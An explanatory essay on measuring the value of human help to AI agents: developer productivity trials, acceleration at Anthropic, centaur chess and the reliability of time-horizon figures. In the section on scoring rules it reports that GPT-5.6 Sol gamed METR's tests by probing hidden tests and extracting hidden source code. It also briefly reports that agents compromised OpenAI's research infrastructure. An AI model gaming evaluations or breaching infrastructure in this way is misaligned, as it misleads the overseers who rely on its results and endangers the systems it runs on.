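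Adoption is weak evidence of quality. If the professionals noticed only half of the faulty contributions, as reviewers did in the Magentic-UI studies, they adopted as many faulty ones as they fixed or threw away. The labels cover only contributions that participants acted on, so output they skipped without comment doesn't count as rejected. Participants rated the quality of their results four or five out of five in about 85% of sessions, but they were judging their own work.

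KOLAB includes only sessions in which professionals worked with Claude, so it can't show whether the professionals would have finished sooner without Claude or whether Claude would have succeeded without them. It is more useful for studying the drawbacks of collaboration. Participants tended to rate the experience lower in sessions where they did more of their own work while an agent was running. The correlation is weak (−0.24), and harder problems might explain both the extra work and the lower ratings, but it is consistent with the idea that keeping track of two pieces of work at once takes effort.

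Hayati and colleagues also asked AI models to predict from the recordings whether a professional would adopt, modify or reject a contribution. GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% on a measure where perfect prediction scores 100%. A model that could predict rejection could ask a question before handing over its work and save the person some of the checking, but at these scores the models would often ask at the wrong time.

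### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial by METR, found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI than when they worked without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

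The developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI, but Simon Willison, a programmer, notes on his blog that they estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. A task that took ten hours without AI would have taken 11.9 with it, and the developer would have believed it took eight. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how people perform without AI.

Willison suspects that the tools take longer to learn than most people expect. The main tool in the trial was Cursor, an AI code editor, and 56% of the developers had never used it. Another possible reason is that the developers knew their projects well. Maintainers work much faster on their own code than outsiders do, so an agent that saves a newcomer a day may save a maintainer very little. The trial also used tools from early 2025, and many developers now use agents that work for much longer without help.

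The study's design also had limits. A participant writing on domenic.me notes that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the result depends on averaging over enough tasks for their differences to cancel out. The participant also found that having the screen recorded prevented distraction, but in ordinary work developers may easily get distracted while waiting for an AI.

A single trial is also a poor guide to what the next one would find. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated the range of results to expect if effects varied as much between studies of AI as they do between trials in medicine and economics. The range ran from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence about the developers and tools in that trial, but much weaker evidence about AI assistance in general.

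METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had decided that the data were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The raw results had moved in AI's favour. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

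Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that 100 tasks take ten hours each by hand, and AI cuts 30 of them to two hours each but makes no difference to the other 70. The true saving is 24% of total time. If developers withhold 20 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers see a saving of only 10%.

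The study had other problems besides the choice of tasks. METR had lowered its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Some participants didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality in the two conditions, such as more tests or documentation in one than the other, so the times were not always for equivalent work. METR (2026) concludes that AI probably sped these developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

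TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger gains within the same data. The estimated time saving was 6% overall, 25% for the developer who saved the most, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, which supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have raised the average. But even on the submitted tasks that developers thought most promising, savings fell well short of the tenfold savings that some described.

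Neither trial tested agents working alone. This mattered little in early 2025, when agents could finish few tasks of this kind without help. In a trial today, a large saving would be hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work the agent could have done by itself.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

If people won't work without AI, researchers can compare two models instead. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants spent eight hours speeding up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

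This design avoids most of the problems of the earlier trial. Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand, and nobody had to give up AI. The study also counted only the hours people spent actively working, so the result, 3.6 hours saved, measures human time, which is what matters for assisted value.

A group can reach a fixed level of performance much sooner than another and still finish with only slightly better output. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run. One group cuts this to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. A second group gets there in 4.4 hours, but by then the easy improvements are gone, and by the end of the eight hours it has only cut the time to 17 minutes. The second group reached the 20-minute mark 1.8 times as fast, but its final script takes only 15% less time to run than the first group's.

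The result also covers only one task, and one that suits agents. A program can measure how fast a script runs, and agents often do this kind of work well without help, as Fable 5 did when it set a record for training an image classifier. The pilot's 1.8 is uplift relative to an older model, so it doesn't show complementarity. Participants with Fable 5 may have done better simply because Fable 5 is better alone, and they may even have contributed less than people using Opus 4.6. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its research posts.

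Hua's paper of November 2026 found that the amount of merged work barely changed when people lost access to the same model, Fable 5, for about two and a half weeks. If they had gone back to a model like Opus 4.6 and the pilot's ratio applied to all their work, output would have fallen by about 44%. The effect may have been smaller because people switched to a model nearly as good as Fable 5, put in more hours, or merged work they had started earlier. Most of their tasks may also have been ones where a better model makes little difference, unlike the optimization task in the pilot. The interruption shows only how much Fable 5 added over whatever people used in its place, so a small effect doesn't mean that agents as a whole contribute little.

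Self-reported gains are larger than those measured in most of the trials. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. Their median estimate for speed was 3 times. Estimates for speed are usually larger because people use AI for some tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

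There are good reasons to discount these figures. Participants estimated in retrospect that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. But developers in the trial took about one and a half times as long as they believed. If people misjudged their speed by the same factor in 2026, a reported speed-up of 3 times would be an actual speed-up of 2 times.

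### Acceleration at Anthropic

AI companies have combined people and agents on a much larger scale than any trial, and their records can show whether research has sped up, though the agents' running time alone is not enough to tell. By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that running time includes retries and abandoned experiments.

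METR tried to measure results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had people and AI working together in both periods, so the assessment doesn't compare this joint work with people or AI working alone.

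According to METR, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR based its judgment on about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from 12 August to 29 October. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and conversations with researchers who could explain them. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

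Faster progress could have causes other than AI assistance. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out one, growth in the computing power used to train models. Its researchers' best guess was that AI assistance explained much of the rest, but a comparison over time can't isolate the effect of that assistance as random assignment can.

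METR also gave reasons why the factor of two might be too high. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence.

METR's understanding in the assessment was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. If that is right, much of the acceleration came from people using AI, and little of it came from AI replacing them in the most important work.

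Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's but sounded lower in public. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

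Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could list the kinds of evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss, but the redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration. Publishing everything would not have resolved the uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

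## When human help stops adding value

A person can improve on an agent's result only when the agent would have fallen short alone. As agents get better at a given task, human help therefore adds less, and it can eventually take more effort than it is worth. How soon that happens depends partly on whether people keep giving agents the same tasks.

### The same task with better agents

The table covers an eight-hour task, with the constant failure rate used earlier and an agent whose 50% horizon grows fourfold at each step. The last column describes a fallible person who fixes 80% of the agent's failures but ruins 5% of its successes by wrongly correcting them.

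| Horizon | Agent alone succeeds | Most that perfect checking can add | Human time that gain is worth | Change with a fallible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6% | 94 points | 7.5 hours | +75 points |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50 points | 4 hours | +38 points |
| 32 hours | 84% | 16 points | 76 min | +9 points |
| 128 hours | 96% | 4 points | 20 min | −1 point |

By the break-even rule, a gain of 4 points on an eight-hour task is worth about 20 minutes of a person's time. Once the horizon reaches 128 hours, a 30-minute review therefore takes more time than it saves, unless a hidden failure would do more damage than having to redo the task. If such a failure would waste 100 hours of other people's work, perfect checking would be worth about four hours of a person's time.

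False alarms matter more as agents improve, because there are more right results to spoil. If p is the agent's success rate, a the share of failures the person repairs and b the share of successes they spoil, the success rate changes by

a(1 − p) − bp

A person who fixes 80% of an agent's failures still does more harm than good if they spoil more than 15% of its successes at a 32-hour horizon, or more than 3.5% at 128 hours. In the Magentic-UI studies, reviewers rejected up to 17% of correct answers, depending on the display. Rejecting a correct answer mostly wastes time if the person asks for a fresh run instead of changing the answer.

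Human help keeps its value for longer if failure rates fall as a task goes on. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, perfect checking could still add 26 points at a 32-hour horizon and 12 points at 128 hours.

### Longer tasks for better agents

If people assign tasks four times as long each time the agent's horizon quadruples, the agent alone still succeeds 6% of the time, and perfect checking can still raise the success rate by as much as 94 percentage points. At a 128-hour horizon, the task would take a person 512 hours, and the full gain would be worth 480 hours of work.

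Tasks don't have to grow that fast to keep the average time lost to failure steady. When a task's length t is short compared with the horizon H, the chance of failure is about 0.69t/H, so the average loss is about 0.69t²/H hours. Doubling the task's length quadruples the loss unless the horizon also grows, and a horizon four times as long keeps the loss the same. For example, the average loss is about 1.3 hours for both an eight-hour task at a 32-hour horizon and a 16-hour task at a 128-hour horizon. But longer tasks also take longer to check. If a full review takes a sixteenth of the task's length, it saves more time than it takes only on tasks longer than about an eleventh of the horizon.

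OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that people are giving agents longer tasks. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users of the company's Codex agent had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, 70.2% had made one that would take more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. This last share had grown fastest since December, from a low base.

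These figures are shares of users, so they are weak evidence about the typical request. If one request in 100 is longer than eight hours, someone who makes 30 requests has a 26% chance of making at least one that long. The share can also rise just because people use Codex more. A language model estimated the request lengths, and OpenAI treats the estimates as a rough guide. The data therefore can't show whether tasks are getting longer as fast as horizons are.

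OpenAI's September report on its own researchers is closer to the fixed-task calculation, because it groups tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups from January to July. But OpenAI found that agents still needed considerable steering, especially on complex tasks. Consistent with this, a high share of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention.

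The clearest sign that human help is losing value would be a month-to-month fall in that share while success rates held up or rose. A single figure for six months can't show this. It also leaves out failed tasks, including any where people stepped in without changing the outcome.

The report also sorts the agents' output by research activity. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The volume of text probably understates planning, since one paragraph can determine a month's work. Still, OpenAI says people continue to set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

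Human help with troubleshooting seems to have lost value for some researchers. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and they don't appear to be asking in other human-run channels instead. A researcher with a broken experiment can usually tell quickly whether a suggested fix works, so trying an AI agent first wastes little time if its suggestion fails.

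### Why help loses value

Agents may correct their own mistakes. On LongCLI-Bench, test results alone produced most of the improvement that human help did.

Other AI systems may take over the checking. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used OpenAI models to find and screen experiments on people working with AI and extract their data, then used a Claude model to audit samples of 30 papers. The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each step. Even if the auditor misses nothing, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers. The researchers also warn that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

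Agents may also gain judgment, as their progress on METR's evaluation-design task suggests. In all these cases, people have less to fix. But human help can also lose value while the agent still makes errors, because people either can't assess its work anymore or stop trying. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. In another cited study, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves, human help loses value faster than the table suggests.

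Finally, waiting for a person may take longer than redoing failed work. Suppose an agent gets through the eight-hour task in one hour, but each check makes it wait 30 minutes for a reply. If the agent has a two-hour horizon and a person checks its work after each quarter of the task, it finishes in about six hours on average. With only an automatic test at the end, it needs an average of 16 attempts, which take 16 hours. At a 32-hour horizon, the human checks slow the agent down, and it averages about 3.1 hours with them and 1.2 hours without them. Waits may get longer as each person supervises more agents, and a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more at once.

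### Experiments with people, AI and both

The best-known evidence that human involvement can make results worse comes from experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

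People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

One group of experiments shows the difference clearly because it varied the task but kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

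| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one. If people corrected a fifth of the AI's errors, they must also have overruled about 13% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

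These experiments differ from long agent tasks in important ways. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. About 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options. When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the work. The analysis also left out tasks that one of them can't do alone, even if they can do them together. The loss may also have been shrinking, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

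The October 2026 analysis covers generative AI and shares few studies with the first. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. But only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, the loss persisted with the newer models, and people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

The finding that human-AI combinations gain where people are stronger looks less secure. In the new analysis, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. People alone are the stronger baseline in the second case, so the earlier gain of 0.46 apparently did not recur at that size. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they tested, and they treat this as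 a hypothesis for future experiments. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the models were probably well behind today's.

A person who is less accurate than the AI models can still help by making different mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and they decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the group is right 86% of the time. If the two models always make the same errors, they always vote together, so the person can't change the result and the group stays at 80%.

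Human help seems to add value in medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors. Such a group doesn't depend on one person knowing when to overrule the AI.

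### Human–computer chess teams

Chess has a longer record, covering the years when machines went from rivalling the best players to far surpassing them. In 1998, the year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a chess program, or engine. The engine would calculate and catch blunders while the person planned. Players call such a pair a centaur.

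Eight "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let people, engines and centaurs (teams of people and engines) compete against one another. Two amateurs who were skilled with chess software won the first, against a field that included grandmasters. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although engines were already stronger than any human player.

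The evidence on move quality is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to judge 850 performances from these tournaments and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the engines playing alone.

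Centaurs were still competitive in 2014. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that one led a 30-player tournament on tie-break after 18 of 29 rounds. In a large tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by participants, Ozymandias gives a draw rate of 89%.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 players through ordinary, centaur (human plus engine) and engine-only chess tournaments up to 2017. In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. This advantage almost disappeared in the other two formats, where results depended on skill at choosing, adjusting and working with engines. That skill was unrelated, or even negatively related,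 to chess skill. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine-only games. The study explains why some centaurs beat others, but it doesn't test whether a centaur beats an engine playing alone.

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and may use engines. Edwards, who had just won the world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, the top choice of the engines of the time was a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. He found a move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for them to calculate.

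Engines built on neural networks have largely closed that gap. In a game from the championship final, which began in 2020, Edwards planned to force one of his opponent's pawns forward step by step until the position collapsed. The first part took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw. He won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. According to Edwards, strong events now regularly end without a single win.

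A simulation suggests why the human contribution faded. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Maia, a chess program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, one trained by playing against itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a third program chose between them. With partners of similar strength, the better one averaged 0.40 points per game when playing alone, counting a draw as half a point. The pair averaged 0.54 with a chooser trained on game results, and 0.80 when the chooser could simulate how each move would play out against the opponent.

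As Leela got stronger, the realistic choosers soon stopped improving on Leela alone, but the chooser that could look ahead still improved on it. The weaker partner still suggested valuable moves, but the realistic choosers couldn't pick them out. A person supervising a much stronger agent may face the same problem if some of their objections are right but they can't tell which.

### How far other work resembles chess

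*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) argues that when a machine is far better at a decision, a person has few chances to improve it and many to make it worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people to remain useful in setting objectives, choosing tools, handling exceptions and governing the system. The tournament results partly support this, since skill with engines continued to matter after chess skill had stopped helping. But only seven of the 84 groups of recent chess studies they reviewed evaluated how well people and machines complement each other, and the review's categories don't distinguish combinations that do better than the person alone from those that do better than either the person or the machine alone.

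Others expect the human share to disappear. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful human-machine pairing would last more than ten years. A commenter replied that games with limited options and full information don't generalize so easily. Human help stayed useful for longer than that in correspondence chess if we count from Deep Blue's victory in 1997, since Edwards was still winning through his own research in 2017.

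Several features of chess make it easier for machines to take over completely. The rules define winning, so nobody has to decide the goal. At work, the goal is often partly in the user's head, as with the people who thought of their preferred toothpaste only when an agent chose another. Both chess players can also see the whole board, whereas an employee may know about a customer's complaint or a planned change that appears in none of the agent's files. Agents could learn more of this as companies record more of their work, but somebody still has to supply whatever is missing. Krakowski and colleagues also caution that chess is better defined and less uncertain than most business decisions.

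Chess also limits how much a better plan can help. Once both sides rarely make mistakes, most games end in a draw, and a better plan may not change the result. Most work has no such limit. A person who no longer needs to check an agent's eight-hour task can give it a 64-hour one. An agent with a 128-hour horizon would fail that task 29% of the time, so perfect checking would be worth about 19 hours. That is more than twice the 7.5 hours it was worth on the eight-hour task, when the agent's horizon was two hours.

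Chess is therefore a better guide to the parts of a job that a program can score, such as making code run faster, than to choosing what to build. An engine can play itself millions of times and learn the result of every game, but a research group can't finish every possible project to find out which is best. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which is some evidence that people still find reasons to step in.

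A task's success rate does not reflect some human decisions. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then restored the service with more restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause delayed work the agents might have completed successfully, but it was meant to make the systems safer to run.

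## How to read time-horizon figures when a person will be involved

According to Faisal, who cites The Information, METR's November update found that leading agents, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, or 40 hours. That is presumably at the usual 50% success rate. Faisal also reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In January, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate, so the new figure is close to the recent trend.

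That trend is faster than some informed forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too conservative. METR's original trend, one doubling every six or seven months, pointed to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Growth from 40 hours at the recent rate would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

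Both dates are uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to METR's earlier data. The models matched past results about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so a supervisor's checking routine that suited last year's agent may waste time on this year's. Under the constant-rate model used earlier, an agent with a four-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task 25% of the time, and one with a 40-hour horizon does so 87% of the time.

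### How uncertain the hours are

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. An agent at the bottom of that range would complete an eight-hour task about 35% of the time, and one at the top about 92%. The interval is wide because the agent passed most of the tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops. METR labelled all horizons above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

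METR calculates the intervals around its time-horizon figures by repeatedly resampling the tasks and refitting the curve. The intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. They don't cover mistakes in the scoring rules, the human times or the shape of the curve.

GPT-5.6 Sol's long-task score depended heavily on the scoring rules. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol in June than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. Sol sometimes made intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

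METR's standard method counts runs in which the agent cheated as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. For example, if an agent's ten runs at a task include four honest passes, two honest failures and four cheats, its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 67% if they are left out and 80% if they count as passes. Cheating on long tasks has the most effect, because those tasks determine where a strong agent's curve crosses 50%.

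METR considered none of the three figures robust, because the wording of a task and the design of the scaffold can change how often an agent cheats. It concluded from other benchmark results that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing agents. The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant to a user, for whom a gamed result is a failure. But someone who only checks whether the tests pass may think the agent's time horizon is 270 hours. On the constant-rate model, Sol would appear to succeed at 98% of eight-hour tasks but really succeed at 61%, so more than a third of its apparent successes would be false. That share is only illustrative, because METR had doubts about both horizons.

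The human times are uncertain too. Fithian notes that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in the earlier suite because it had no valid timed attempts at them, and Cotra adds that this is more common for long tasks. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times in METR's calculation, the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect: if every human time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Sol's 11.3-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours, before allowing for other uncertainty.

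The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible exception. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be slower than the actual growth.

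Fithian's refitted curve, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's. It implies that going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The choice of curve mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents. A more current problem is that the earlier suite stopped at about 30 hours. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate in longer tasks, so a week-long horizon might be easier or harder to reach than the trend suggests.

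Fithian also estimated each agent's underlying ability on a scale that isn't measured in hours. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. This supports using horizons to compare agents more than it supports using them to predict how many hours of work an agent will complete.

Smaller technical choices also affect the figures. In March, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Horizons at 80% are even less reliable, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit its upper and lower ends separately. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on very long tasks. Moss argues that METR's 80% figures are wrong by an order of magnitude.

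### What makes a horizon too low or too high

Even an accurate time horizon can understate how useful an agent would be with a person's help, because nobody helped the agent during the test. It can also overstate that usefulness, because the test tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, a program scores them, and the agent can often find out quickly whether something it tried has worked.

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* shows both kinds of error in one set of results. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. A run passed if its code satisfied hidden tests written by the person who originally solved the issue. The agent passed 38% of the time, with an interval of about 19 points either way. This was broadly consistent with the model's time horizon of about one hour, since the issues took the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

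METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project, so the success rate fell from 38% under automatic scoring to 0% under manual review. All 15 had at least three kinds of fault. The four that had passed the automatic tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions.

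Yet 0% would be a poor measure of how useful the agent's work was. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a submission up to standard, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These averages imply about 48 minutes for a submission that had failed the tests. The maintainers took 78 minutes to do the whole task themselves, so even a failed submission might have saved about half an hour.

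That saving did not appear in METR's first developer trial, which included both projects and in which people took 19% longer with AI. The repair estimates were rough, and the people who made them did not maintain the projects and had the finished human solution to compare with. A developer at work also has to write instructions, wait, and read the agent's code before knowing what needs repair. Whether an unfinished result saves a person time therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to find the faults.

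The comparison is small, the model is old, and both projects have unusually strict standards for documentation and testing. But work can still pass a test without meeting a professional standard. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, even the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, fell short of the standard for employees. Work below that standard may still be useful to someone willing to finish it.

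A horizon measured on software can also be badly wrong in another field. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the agents misread what they saw. If that ratio still held, an agent with an 11-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of about 7 to 17 minutes when clicking through a web application. In some fields a horizon may mean very little. OpenAI found no correlation between how much a freelance programming task paid and how often a model succeeded at it, which is surprising if pay reflects the hours needed. Fithian cites a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which how long a task takes people only weakly predicted whether AI would succeed at it.

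### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have both published data on how their agents perform on real internal work. Google's data is in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model and its tests. Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google compare these results at 80% success with METR-style horizons estimated from the Epoch index for matching models. The best models available on 1 September had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These last two ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

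Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, the gap is widening, and a supervisor who follows the published trend will relax their checks too early.

Some of the gap may come from whose working time each figure is based on. On METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI measures tasks by the time its own researchers would need, a task it rates at 12 minutes could be rated at 1 to 3.6 hours by METR's method. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

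Measuring at 80% success may also make the gap larger than it would be at 50%. By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. By METR's formula, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at 12 minutes and 46% of the time at about three hours has a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about 11 times its 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was only four to six times the 80% one, so the gap at 50% would be roughly 12 to 18 times instead of 33. One explanation is that agents fail some short internal tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing fact or an ambiguous request. A person can often fix those problems in a minute or two.

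Together, these two adjustments could explain most of the gap, but both are guesses. The first assumes that OpenAI uses its researchers' times and that METR's ratio applies to them. The second assumes that the two OpenAI figures describe similar agents and tasks.

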